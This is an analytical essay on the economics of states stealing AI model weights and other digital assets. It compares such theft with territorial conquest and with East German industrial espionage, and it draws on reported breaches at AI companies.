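# What States Gain by Stealing AI Model Weights and Other Digital Assets

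## What is stolen and how the payoff is counted

Model weights are the learned numbers that make a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model work. A developer can spend hundreds of millions of dollars producing them, but they are stored in a computer file, and anyone who copies it can run the model if they have enough suitable chips. That makes weights an obvious target for foreign intelligence services, alongside older targets such as source code and industrial research. A state's gain from the theft is harder to determine because it depends on what the state could have had without stealing: its own model, an imitation of a rival's, a free model from the internet, or paid access.

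### Weights, training and inference

A very small model shows what weights are. Suppose an estate agent predicts house prices with the rule

price = *a* × floor area + *b* × number of rooms

and looks for the values of *a* and *b* that best fit ten thousand past sales. That search is training, and the two numbers it yields are the weights. Once the agent has them, pricing another house takes one line of arithmetic and none of the sales records. This is inference: using a trained model to get answers. A thief who copies down *a* and *b* can price houses as well as the agent can, without having collected a single sale.

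Large AI models work on the same principle, with vastly more numbers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes them as networks of simple processing units arranged in layers, where each weight is the strength of one connection. In pre-training, the stage that needs the most computing power, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model with further examples and with rewards for good outputs. RAND, an American research institute, describes weights as the learnable parameters that "encode the core capabilities" of a model. RAND uses "frontier model" for one that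 matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its time.

A thief who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for inference, which means running the model to produce answers. A single answer costs very little compared with training, but the total grows with use, and newer models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer need more compute (chips and processing time) for each reply.

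Because training and inference are separate, a company can sell the use of a model while keeping its weights secret. A customer types a question, or has a program send it through an application programming interface (API). The company's servers do the inference and send back only the answer. Some developers instead publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models. The estate agent could also try to keep *a* and *b* secret by quoting prices over the telephone, but a caller could work out both from two well-chosen enquiries. A frontier model has far too many weights to work out this way, although a rival can still acquire some of its abilities by training another model on a large number of its answers, which is called distillation.

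A developer can stop someone from misusing access to a model by cancelling their key, but it can't cancel a stolen copy of the weights on someone else's computers. In April 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key. They had used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the route had stayed open for several weeks, nobody took any weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it.

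### What a state might take

Weights are one of several digital assets that a state could go after:

- Model weights let the holder run the model, and retrain it, on its own hardware.
- Research secrets are the unpublished methods, code and experimental results that tell a developer how to train a better model.
- Source code is the human-readable text of a program, from which a thief can rebuild a product or look for its weak points.
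- Training data are the examples a model learns from, after the developer's staff have collected, cleaned and labelled them.
- Cryptocurrency keys are secret numbers that authorise payments, so that whoever holds them can move the money.

Weights, research secrets, code and data are non-rival, meaning the owner can still use them after a theft, whereas an owner loses coins when a thief moves them. Weights are also only part of a finished product. Bengio and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. A thief with only the weights would have to build the rest.

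### The payoff formula

For a state deciding whether to steal, the payoff of theft is

payoff = *p* × (*V* − *A*) − *C* − *F*

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* the value of the stolen asset to the state, *A* the value of its best alternative, *C* the cost of the operation and *F* the expected punishment.

To succeed, intruders who get in must still find the complete file, copy it out before anyone stops them, and hand it to people who can make it run. If each of these three steps has an 80 per cent chance of success, all three will succeed only about half the time.

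The bracket, *V* − *A*, is the gain, where *A* is the value of the AI a state would have if the theft failed. That would be whichever of four options is most useful after subtracting what it costs to obtain: its own model, a distilled one, an open-weight one, or bought access. The gain therefore depends heavily on lead time, the months before the best alternative matches the stolen model. In data from 2025 that Bengio and colleagues reproduce, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about a year on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiled from 39 benchmarks. For a thief who takes a model already on sale, that year is a rough ceiling on the lead time. A state with strong developers of its own would get less, while a thief who reached an unreleased model might get more.

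If the stolen model is worth *g* more per month than the alternative, and the lead time is *L* months, the gain is *g* × *L*, or about half that if the alternative catches up steadily over the period instead of all at once.

*C* covers salaries, bribes and the undisclosed software flaws that an intrusion uses up, since a victim who discovers a flaw will repair it. *F* is the chance that the victim works out who did it, multiplied by the harm from the response, such as sanctions, indictments or retaliation in kind. The state incurs *C* and risks *F* even when the theft fails, so neither is multiplied by *p*.

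### Cost, gain and loss

The formula doesn't include what the asset cost to make. That cost matters mainly when the state would otherwise have paid to build an equally good model, because stealing then saves it the money. If the state would have made do with a free model, the developer's cost doesn't affect the state's gain. The victim's loss is a separate quantity, and it can be far smaller or far larger than either the development cost or the state's gain.

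An invented example shows how much a model's development cost, the thief's gain and the developer's loss can differ. A developer spends $500 million on a model. A state copies the weights and uses them inside its own ministries, where the model does work worth $200 million a year more than the best free model could do. Six months later a free model of equal ability appears, so the state has gained $100 million. The developer still has the weights and its customers, and loses perhaps $20 million on the investigation and on rebuilding its systems. If the state also posts the weights online, its own gain hardly changes, but the developer's customers can now run the model without paying the developer, which might lose $1 billion in sales.

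With the same figures, the payoff can be small. If the quiet version of the theft has a one-in-four chance of success, the operation costs $10 million and the expected punishment is $10 million, the payoff is 0.25 × 100 − 10 − 10, or $5 million. If the free model arrives after three months instead of six, the gain halves and the payoff becomes a loss of $7.5 million, even though the developer's costs and security are unchanged.

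A real trade in stolen access has the same structure. In what Google's security teams call "LLMjacking", criminals hijack a company's account with a provider of large language models and resell the use of it. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports Google's finding that fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and reached a total of $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access. The victim loses the amount billed at the provider's price, while the thief gains whatever buyers on an illicit market will pay, which is presumably less because they could have bought access legitimately. The cost of developing the model doesn't directly affect either amount.

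Writing on AI security tends to conflate these quantities. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, calls weights "the end-product of that entire investment" and warns that an adversary who stole them could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". The first remark is about cost and the second is about the loss to the victim's country. Both could be right without establishing how much the thief gains. "Years" also looks high for a released model if the free alternative is only about one year behind, because the lead would then disappear in about a year without any theft. A government that sees the victim's country as a rival may count the damage to it as a benefit in its own right, and that benefit belongs in *V* as a judgement about what the state wants.

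### The public record

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. They noted other breaches at leading AI companies, including one in which intruders got into Microsoft's email systems.

The nearest thing to a case since then appears to be a pair of intrusions at Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs and helps to train models for more than 10,000 business customers. On 6 October 2026 Fireworks discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. It initially reported no sign of unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets, according to the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026). On 24 October an intruder got in by another route, a breached cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines, and ran an unauthorised workload there. On 9 November Fireworks revised its account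 of the early October breach, saying it had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). ("Secrets" here means passwords and similar credentials.) *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the notice, describes the incomplete models as unfinished model weights and adds that the continuing investigation might still uncover further damage.

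Whether this is the first public theft of weights depends partly on the definition. Someone did gain unauthorized access to weights, but they belonged to unfinished models of Fireworks' customers, and the press reports do not describe any of them as a frontier model. Fireworks linked the early October intrusion to a financially motivated criminal group. Claims Journal notes that the company gave no information about who carried out the later one. So there still seems to be no confirmed case of a state stealing the weights of a frontier model. The Fireworks case does show that an early all-clear can be unreliable, since a month passed between the first notices and the admission that models were involved.

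The lack of public reports may be weak evidence that no weights have been stolen, because a theft becomes public only if someone detects it and then discloses it. Detection is difficult because copying a file leaves the original in place, and a state can run the model inside its own ministries without any outward sign. AI developers also lack the classified threat intelligence that governments have, as Bengio and colleagues point out. At Anthropic, contractors misused access for weeks until an outside tip exposed them, and a foreign intelligence service would probably be harder to catch. Even when a theft is detected, a company with customers and investors has an interest in keeping quiet, and an intelligence service may want to protect its sources.

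If victims detect half of all thefts and three in ten detected thefts become public, then 15 per cent of all thefts become public. If three independent thefts had taken place, the chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.85³, or 61 per cent. For twenty thefts, it would be about 4 per cent. On these guesses, the lack of public reports is strong evidence against large-scale theft but very weak evidence against a handful of cases. If only 2 per cent of thefts become public, the chance of hearing about none of twenty rises to about 67 per cent, so the lack of reports is weak evidence even against large-scale theft.

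The lack of publicly known cases is stronger evidence against some kinds of theft than others. If a state had published a stolen frontier model or sold it widely, somebody would probably have recognised it. But the public record would look the same as it does now if a state were quietly using a stolen model internally, or if states had calculated that the payoff was negative and never tried.

Disclosure rules could make the record more informative. A June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026), classes the unauthorised exfiltration (copying out) of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident". But developers can only report thefts they have noticed.

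## Whether conquest pays, and what changes when wealth is a file

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model, so there is no record of what such a theft brought in. States have a much longer record of taking wealth by invasion, and scholars have argued for over a century about whether it pays. Much of the argument depends on the form a rich country's wealth takes, because an army can carry off grain and machinery more easily than it can make use of skilled people. Model weights store skill in a file that a thief can copy, even if an invading army might never find it.

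### Why conquest might not pay

Norman Angell, an English journalist, argued in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that conquest no longer made economic sense for modern trading nations. According to *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (Brooks, 1999), the main liberal argument is that a state that conquers a trading partner destroys a market for its own exports. Angell also pointed to the ties between capital markets, since an army that ruins a rival's banks may ruin the loans that its own country's banks have made there.

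The political scientist Richard Rosecrance restated the case in *The Rise of the Trading State* (1986). By then many scholars thought nationalism alone had made conquest unprofitable, because a modern population under occupation strikes, sabotages and works slowly, while the occupier pays for troops to control it. In a 1996 article Rosecrance added an argument about mobility. An invading army can seize land, but skilled people can leave and take their knowledge with them, and money can leave even faster. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Saddam Hussein's forces ransacked the bank computers in Kuwait City and found that the money had already left by electronic transfer.

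Stephen Van Evera, another political scientist, argued in 1990 that policing a conquered high-technology economy would destroy much of the wealth the occupier came for. Workers in such an economy need information, so it depends on a free press, foreign travel, personal computers and photocopiers. These also spread subversive ideas, so an occupier would have to ban them.

### Liberman's five occupations

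Peter Liberman thought that these writers underestimated brutality. Liberman (1993), in *The Spoils of Conquest*, argued that ruthless invaders can repress opposition in an industrial society and force it to collaborate. A book, *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), followed, in which he examined five cases:

- Belgium and Luxembourg under German rule in the First World War
- the Ruhr and Rhineland under French-led troops in 1923 and 1924
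- Japan's colonies between 1910 and 1945
- western Europe under the Nazis from 1940 to 1944
- eastern Europe under Soviet control from 1945 to 1989.

Liberman measured a conqueror's success by "cumulativity", the rate at which it extracts resources from captured territory as a share of the rate it achieves at home. Suppose a state can put 40 per cent of its own output into a war effort, and it conquers a neighbour that produces $60 billion a year. It would extract $24 billion a year at full cumulativity and $12 billion at 50 per cent. Liberman thought half the value of a committed ally was a conservative estimate of a conquered country's worth, provided that the occupier was ruthless enough and the country developed enough.

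Liberman also argued that modernity can help an occupier. People who no longer farm can't feed themselves, so an occupier can tell them to work or starve. The technologies on Van Evera's list help the police as well as the resistance, and Liberman expected miniature microphones, video cameras and computerised records to help the police more. Conquest did not pay in Belgium during the First World War or in the first phase of the Ruhr occupation, and he attributed both failures to a lack of ruthlessness. That explanation needs a measure of ruthlessness that is independent of the outcome, because otherwise any occupation that lost money could be called soft.

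Liberman's balance sheet leaves out the cost of the war and any sanctions that outside states impose, as well as some benefits, such as removing a hostile neighbour or gaining a strategic position. He accepted that conquest usually doesn't pay once the fighting and the reaction of rivals are counted. In the payoff formula, he was estimating *V*, the value of the prize after the costs of running it, and setting aside *C*, the cost of the operation, and *F*, the expected punishment. Estimating *V* separately is useful because if the prize is worth a lot, only the cost of taking it and the fear of retaliation deter an attack. Likewise, the more a model is worth to a state that might steal it, the more preventing the theft depends on the developer's security and the victim government's threats.

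### The criticism of Liberman's cases

Brooks accepted that Liberman had shown popular resistance to be far from automatic, but doubted that the five cases could support the general conclusion. Liberman included only occupations in which the conqueror had won and had enough control to attempt extraction. This tends to exclude countries that resist hard on the battlefield, which are probably also the ones that would resist an occupier. Some of the reasons France fell quickly in 1940 may also have made it easy to exploit. Britain held out, so nobody knows how hard it would have been for Germany to run.

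The Soviet case is the only one from after the Second World War, and Brooks thought it the weakest. The Soviet Union removed a great deal from East Germany in the first years but got little from the other countries it occupied, and it later paid to keep the empire going. A 1987 RAND study put the cost of the whole empire at up to 3 per cent of Soviet national product in 1980. Eastern Europe accounted for 64 per cent of that spending, or about 1.9 per cent of national product. In 1988 a report that put the subsidy to the east European allies at $17 billion a year shocked the Soviet premier, Nikolai Ryzhkov.

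Liberman answered that the allies spent more on their armed forces than they received in subsidies, so Moscow still gained overall. This assumes that east European armies benefited the Soviet Union, which is doubtful for Hungary and Czechoslovakia after Soviet troops had invaded both. Brooks's argument is stronger, although the Soviet case is weak evidence about the richest economies. Eastern Europe lagged well behind the West, as Brooks acknowledged, and central planning would probably have held it back under any ruler.

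### Why a knowledge economy is a poor prize

Brooks then argued that, even if the population did not resist, conquest would pay much less than it used to because the most advanced economies now depend more on knowledge than on land or heavy machinery.

Rosecrance's point about flight is part of the case, but Brooks gave it little weight because a fast and ruthless invader can close the borders before most people get out. The greater difficulty is moving the wealth home. An invader could once ship back food stocks and machine tools, but much of the machinery in an advanced factory is now of little use without the people trained to run and service it. The Soviet Union took a number of German scientists after 1945, but moving more than a few key people would soon break up the economy the invader wanted.

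Investment would also stop. New products need risk capital, which investors supply only if they believe that the government won't confiscate the proceeds. An invader, which the economist Mancur Olson called a "roving bandit", usually has a short time horizon, and no court or electorate in the conquered country can hold it to a promise. The invader could invest its own capital instead, but would then have less to invest at home.

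Innovation would suffer for a related reason. An occupier has to make sure people are working and aren't helping the resistance. Supervising a bricklayer is fairly simple, but a supervisor can't tell whether an engineer staring at the wall is idle or solving a problem. Tighter supervision tends to reduce the number of new ideas, and both this loss and the lack of capital get worse over time.

An invader may also capture only part of a production line. If one country makes a car's engine, another its body and another its transmission, an invader who captures the transmission factory still has to build or buy the other parts. Foreign customers will look for another supplier because they expect sanctions, damage or confiscation. Without new investment, the factory soon becomes outdated.

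Brooks also argued that companies can obtain much of what a state would send an army to take. By 1989, a quarter of Canada's 500 largest corporations were subsidiaries of American companies. The United States could conquer Canada, he wrote, but had no reason to. This argument concerns *A*, the best alternative, while his others mostly concern *V*.

None of these arguments is decisive alone, and Brooks didn't claim that any of them was. They are deductions from economic theory, and they haven't been tested because no state has conquered a fully modern economy.

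### Productivity and Persian Gulf oil

Oil fits this account poorly. Reserves can't be moved, they don't need risk capital to stay valuable, and a few thousand workers at a guarded site can pump the oil. Yet powerful countries have mostly stopped conquering weak states that have a lot of it. In *Crude Calculations*, Coe and Markowitz (2021) attribute this to the productivity of the would-be conqueror.

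Higher productivity has two opposite effects. Each soldier, engineer and truck that a state sends to war could have produced more at home, which raises the opportunity cost of conquest. But a more productive state may also need fewer of them to win. A simplified version of the reasoning goes as follows. Suppose an invasion takes *N* workers for a year, and each would otherwise have produced *w*. The opportunity cost is *N* × *w*. If civilian productivity rises by a factor *c*, each worker would now have produced *c* × *w*. If military productivity rises by a factor *m*, the invasion takes only *N*/*m* workers. The new cost is

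(*c*/*m*) × *N* × *w*

so the cost rises if civilian productivity has grown faster than military productivity. If both double, nothing changes. If civilian productivity triples while military productivity rises by half, the cost doubles.

Coe and Markowitz document that since at least 1950, investment in innovation has gone mostly to civilian purposes. Conquest should therefore have become less profitable for productive states. To measure the effect, they used the costs of comparable wars to estimate upper and lower bounds on the profit from conquering the Persian Gulf's oil and gas reserves, for the United States in 2003 and for Iraq in 1990. On net, higher productivity reduced the profit, by enough to make conquest generally unprofitable for today's high-productivity states. The result covers one region and one kind of wealth, but oil and gas are especially tempting targets, so the explanation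 should hold at least as well for targets that are harder to exploit.

### The same arguments applied to a model file

Industrial spies have always avoided the expense of occupation, as East Germany's did when they copied West German technology. A model file differs from earlier stolen technology in how much working skill it contains. Stealing one therefore avoids several of the problems that make conquest unprofitable.

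Coe and Markowitz think that high productivity has discouraged rich states from conquest, but it gives them little reason to refrain from theft, which takes far fewer people. Suppose that an invasion takes 200,000 people for a year and a theft takes 50, and that each person would otherwise have produced $100,000. The invasion costs $20 billion in lost output and the theft costs $5 million. If the country becomes five times as productive and needs the same number of people, the invasion costs $100 billion and the theft $25 million. The extra $80 billion is enough to put a rich state off invading almost anyone, but the extra $20 million is hardly noticeable in an intelligence budget.

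Flight is no obstacle either, since a model can't leave on its own. But its owner could delete it or move it, and the Kuwaiti bank accounts suggest that it would end up out of an invader's reach. Staff who see an army approaching have time to send the weights abroad and wipe the servers. A network intruder gives no such warning, and deleting the original afterwards doesn't affect the stolen copy. For this kind of wealth, invasion is less reliable than hacking and far more expensive.

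The thief also has no population to control. Nobody can go on strike and there is no press to censor, so the dispute between Liberman and the earlier writers over resistance doesn't arise. Liberman's condition that the conqueror must be ruthless doesn't apply either, so a mild government could exploit a stolen model as fully as a brutal one. Supervision is easier too, because the thief can give the model the same problem a thousand times and compare the answers, which is impossible with a captured engineer. Even a long series of tests may miss some faults, however.

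Brooks's point about machines without their workers only partly applies to model weights. A model can write a program or analyse a document without anyone from the company that trained it, so most of the skill is in the stolen file. But the thief still needs chips, and engineers to rebuild the rest of the product, and so has only one part of a production chain, like the owner of the transmission factory. A state with its own large data centres already has the chips, which are the most expensive of the missing parts.

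The arguments about capital and innovation apply differently to theft. A conqueror gets the whole economy but then deprives it of both. A thief leaves the victim's company in business, so investors keep funding its research and no foreign government supervises its researchers. The company's next model may therefore be as good as it would have been without the theft. The thief has only a copy of the last model, with no claim on the next one or the team making it.

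A thief has to keep stealing to keep up with the developer. If the developer releases a better model every six months, staying level for two years takes four successful thefts. If each attempt has an 80 per cent chance of success, the chance that all four succeed is about 41 per cent. If each has a 25 per cent chance, it is 0.4 per cent. These figures assume that each attempt is independent, and an intruder with a lasting foothold in the company's network would have better odds. Still, a conqueror who holds a territory gains something from it every year, even if the amount shrinks, while the advantage from a single stolen model ends when the best alternative catches up.

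A model that can do AI research is a partial exception, because it can do some of the work of the team that built it. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that researchers at the frontier companies have largely stopped writing their own code. A stolen model might therefore supply much of the programming for its successor, but it would not supply the company's unpublished experimental results or the people who decide which experiments to run.

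Investors could also react to theft as they would to an invader who confiscates property. If they expected someone to steal and publish every new model, they might stop funding new ones. A state that used its copy secretly would discourage them much less, because the developer would keep its customers. A thief who expects to steal again therefore has some reason to keep the stolen model secret.

Of everything in Brooks's article, the comparison with Canada applies best to AI models. A state that can buy access to a model, or download one nearly as good, has little to gain by stealing it, just as a country whose companies already own its neighbour's best businesses has little to gain by invading. But governments can cut off access. Binder notes that the United States temporarily placed Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, under export controls days after its release. A restriction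 like that gives the countries it excludes more to gain from theft, because their best alternative is now worse. They can still use their own models and open-weight ones, so the increase is limited to what the restricted model can do that those cannot.

### Whether automation makes territory worth seizing again

Some writers expect AI to revive the conquest of territory. Most income in a rich economy now comes from people's work, which is hard for an invader to take. If machines did the work, nearly all income would go to the owners of land, minerals, factories and chips. An invader could seize these and put its own AI systems in charge. There would be no workers to flee, strike or shirk, so Brooks's arguments about skilled labour would fail for an automated factory, much as they do for a file.

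Binder argues that a state's industrial and military strength would no longer depend on the size of its population if AI could do all the cognitive work humans do, which he thinks current systems are not close to. Such AI could operate robots, and the robots could build more robots, so a small country with an automated industry could outgun a populous one without it. Trade might also do less to keep the peace, because Angell's exporter would have less reason to care about a ruined market. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a future in which automated mining, manufacturing and farming make states more self-sufficient and diplomacy through trade less effective.

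However, Binder's own figures also support an argument against conquest. He uses American data on what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. A country that seizes a neighbour of equal size intact doubles its output at once. At today's growth rates, say 3 per cent a year, that saves it 23 years of growth, but if its output already doubles every year, it saves only one. The growth lost to war would also be larger. A war that stops growth for a year leaves the slow-growing economy about 3 per cent smaller than it would have been. It leaves the fast-growing one half the size it would have been, which would cancel the whole gain from seizing the neighbour.

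A war need not stop growth, and a conqueror that doubled in size without delaying its own growth would keep a two-to-one lead over rivals growing at the same rate. Coe and Markowitz's explanation depends on civilian productivity having grown faster than military productivity, which could change. If the same automated factories can make either houses or drones, the two might grow together, and the cost of conquest would stop rising.

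Conquest might be most tempting early on, when automated industry is still small. In Binder's projections, electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and two years the second, and the machine tools for making robots are scarce at the start. Existing power stations and factories would be worth most in those years, because building new ones would take longest. Raw materials look like a weaker motive. Mining is only about 1 per cent of output in his data, and he finds enough minerals for economies far larger than today's, though oil, alone among the resources, would run short. If he is right, an automated country could usually grow faster by building at home than by fighting for another country's minerals.

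### Data centres as a prize

Data centres are already very valuable, even without assuming full automation. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts this year's spending on compute clusters by the largest American technology companies at about $670 billion, or roughly 2 per cent of US national output, and expects worldwide spending on data centres to approach $1 trillion. A conqueror who seizes chips also deprives the previous owner of them, which copying weights does not do.

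Most of the world's advanced AI computing clusters are out of a conqueror's reach. In May 2025, almost three-quarters of them were in the United States, which has nuclear weapons. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a huge economic lead from AI would not let a state take large amounts of territory from a nuclear-armed one. Before nuclear weapons, he writes, size and strength decided wars between great powers. Now such a war is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear escalation. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

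To overcome nuclear deterrence, AI would have to make possible either a first strike that destroyed all of an opponent's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks both unlikely. In a first strike, the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles all at once, through thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse in realistic conditions. A state facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle bombs in instead. These arguments don't rule out a future system that could do either, but an attacker would need great confidence in it before risking its cities for a few data centres, and it is hard to see how it could gain that confidence.

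Fearon makes an exception for non-nuclear opponents and for marginal territory that a nuclear power doesn't regard as vital. Some data centres are in such places. In the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* (2026), Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College discuss the new AI data centres in southern Taiwan. Most analysts expect a Chinese invasion to aim at the main ports or the area around Taipei, in the north, but Vogt and Kollars suggest that an invading force might also need to capture the southern sites, and possibly preserve them. Capturing them would be a reason to alter an invasion plan, but it seems much too small a gain to motivate an invasion, given what a war over Taiwan would cost.

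A captured data centre might also be worth little by the time the invader controlled it. It relies on local supplies of power, water and data, and an attacker or a retreating defender can cut any of these. The sites are also exposed to attack from a distance. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iranian missiles and drones hit three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which disrupted banks and payment services. Another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai a month later. An invader who wants to use a site has to avoid causing such damage while fighting for it, and the defender has a strong reason to cause it anyway.

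The owner may not need explosives, because someone with administrator access in another country could erase the models and data on the machines, much as the Kuwaiti money was moved out before Iraqi soldiers reached the banks. Disabling the chips is harder, because an invader with skilled engineers could wipe the servers and install its own software. A remote command therefore probably protects the files better than it protects the hardware. That could change if manufacturers build controls into the chips themselves, an idea that researchers cited by Kreps and colleagues have been working on.

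A conqueror would also have trouble getting spare parts and replacements. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, an essay on AI-driven growth, points out that the essential steps in making semiconductors are spread across many countries, and that no country could do them all alone without a massive short-term loss of productivity. A conqueror under sanctions couldn't easily replace its chips, while its rivals could buy better ones. This is the same problem as with the transmission factory, and a captured chip plant that depended on foreign machines and materials would have it too. The objection is weaker if the conqueror can build its own supply chain, but then it could make its own chips without a war.

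A state that had already stolen a good model but lacked the chips to run it would have the best reason to seize a data centre. Even for that state, renting computing power abroad or buying smuggled chips would probably be cheaper than starting a war. An attacker that wants to reduce a rival's computing power can bomb its data centres without having to occupy the territory.

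## What economic espionage has returned in the past

Governments rarely reveal what their industrial spies have stolen, so most estimates of economic espionage measure the victims' losses. East Germany is the main exception. When the state collapsed, it left behind a database of the technical secrets its agents had collected in the West, and two economists have used it to estimate how much those secrets helped the industries that received them.

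### The Stasi's records

During the Cold War, Western governments restricted exports of advanced technology to communist countries, and East Germany came to rely on stealing it. A technical section of the Stasi, the Ministry for State Security, carried out the thefts and had about 260 full-time staff by the end of 1988. State companies could ask it for the technology they wanted. In November 1986, Wolfgang Biermann of the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena requested documents and samples of the one-megabit memory chip, and agents delivered parts of the technology in 1988.

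*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) draws on records of 189,725 items that informants supplied between 1968 and 1989. The analysis starts in 1970 because the records for the first two years are incomplete. Each entry gives the date, the source and a few keywords, such as "microelectronics" or "IBM". Glitz and Meyersson matched the most common keywords to 16 industries and could assign 151,627 items this way, of which 100,279 concerned computers, electronics and office equipment. At least half of the 2,968 informants delivered four items or fewer, while one at the East German embassy in Washington delivered 5,344.

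### Measuring the effect

Glitz and Meyersson tried to explain total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't account for. If two factories have identical machines and workforces and one makes twice as much, its TFP is twice as high. They calculated TFP growth by subtracting a third of the growth in capital per worker from the growth in output per worker. If output per worker rises by 9 per cent and capital per worker by 12 per cent, TFP rises by about 5 per cent.

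They then looked at whether East German industries that received more stolen information caught up faster with their West German counterparts. In simplified form, their regression is

change in gap = *ρ* × stolen items + *η* × patent gap − *θ* × initial gap + industry and period effects + error

The gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of West German to East German TFP, and its change is measured over three years. "Stolen items" counts items that arrived in the previous three years, per million euros of the industry's output. The patent gap is the difference between the two countries' patent applications, also relative to output. It is a proxy for ordinary research, for which there are no consistent figures. The initial gap is included because industries that are further behind tend to catch up faster even without espionage. The industry effects control for lasting differences between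 industries, such as chemicals and textiles, and the period effects control for anything that moved the gap in every industry at once.

The estimate of *ρ* was −0.049, which means that an industry with an output of €1 billion would have narrowed its gap by about 5 per cent over three years if it had received 1,000 more items over the previous three. When the economists left out computers and electronics, the Stasi's favourite target, the estimate only weakened to −0.043, so the result doesn't depend on that sector.

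This correlation could arise even if the secrets were useless, for example if the Stasi sent its spies to industries that planners already expected to catch up. It could also understate the benefit of spying, because a burst of invention in West Germany would both widen the gap and give spies more to steal.

To deal with this, Glitz and Meyersson used instrumental variables, which are sources of variation in the flow of secrets that should have nothing to do with an industry's prospects. One was based on the informants already in place in 1970. Most had technical training and a career in a particular company, so the Stasi couldn't easily move them when its priorities changed. The economists predicted each industry's later inflow from where these informants were in 1970 and how much they reported then. The estimate using only this predicted inflow was −0.066.

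The other instrument was the departure of productive informants, many of whom had probably retired or changed jobs for reasons unrelated to the Stasi's plans. Using it gave an estimate of −0.121, more than twice the size of the original. This estimate could be too large if West German counterintelligence worked hardest in the industries that were advancing fastest, since informants would then have disappeared just as the gap was widening. Neither instrument's result was statistically different from the original, and Glitz and Meyersson kept the smaller figure.

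Glitz and Meyersson also ran placebo tests on 18 other developed countries. Secrets that went to East Berlin should not have helped Denmark or Japan to catch up with West Germany, and in 17 of the countries there was no significant effect. In Luxembourg the gap appeared to widen, but one or two false positives are normal in 18 tests at the 10 per cent level. However, the tests do not rule out an effect as large as East Germany's. The pooled estimate for all 18 countries was −0.015, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.058 to 0.028, which includes the East German estimate of −0.038 from the same version of the regression. A separate check is more persuasive. When they examined each Germany's productivity separately, the stolen information was associated with faster growth in East Germany and almost no difference in West Germany.

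### Why the study has two headline figures

Glitz and Meyersson (2020) simulated East German industry without any stolen information to get a single figure for the whole economy. In the version published in the *American Economic Review*, they concluded that the ratio of East to West German TFP would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. Espionage therefore made the ratio about 15 per cent higher than it would have been (1 ÷ 0.867 ≈ 1.15). The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) also gives the 15 per cent figure and puts the gain at roughly €10 billion a year.

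A smaller figure, 6.3 percentage points, comes from the June 2017 working paper and still circulates, but it is actually a percentage increase in the ratio of West German to East German TFP. In 1989, West German TFP was 189 per cent higher than East German TFP, or 2.89 times as high. Without espionage, the simulation added 0.061 to the logarithm of that ratio, which raises the ratio by 6.3 per cent, to 3.07. The gap would therefore have been 207 per cent instead of 189, a difference of 18 percentage points. An August revision, Meyersson and Glitz (2017), reports a gap "9.5% larger", which is probably the same result expressed as a percentage of the original gap, because 207 is between 9 and 10 per cent more than 189.

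In the published article's measure, the June result is a 5.9 per cent fall in the East-to-West ratio. The published figure is 13.3 per cent, so the estimate itself more than doubled, and the change of unit explains almost none of the difference. The regression result changed much less. In June, a one-standard-deviation increase in the flow of information narrowed the gap by 6.9 points, and the American think tank ITIF (2022) gives 7.3 for the published version. Most of the increase in the estimate probably came from the simulation or from revised productivity data.

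A rough calculation shows how much such a simulation depends on the rate at which industries catch up. In the June paper, the average flow of stolen information added about 0.041 to the logarithm of East German TFP every three years. An industry that fell behind also recovered about half of its shortfall in three years. Without espionage, the shortfall would therefore have grown until the recovery in each period equalled the 0.041 lost, which happens at 0.041 ÷ 0.5, or 0.082. The paper's own simulation gives 0.083 if East Germany does no extra research to compensate. If industries recovered only 30 per cent of a shortfall in three years, the loss would eventually reach 0.137. That difference is about two-thirds as large as the change in the headline estimate between drafts, so the 13.3 per cent figure should be given a wide margin of error.

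Even if the larger figure is right, East Germany remained far behind. *Quantifying Trade Secret Theft* puts the 2017 estimate at about 0.3 per cent of extra income a year when spread over two decades.

### Which thefts mattered

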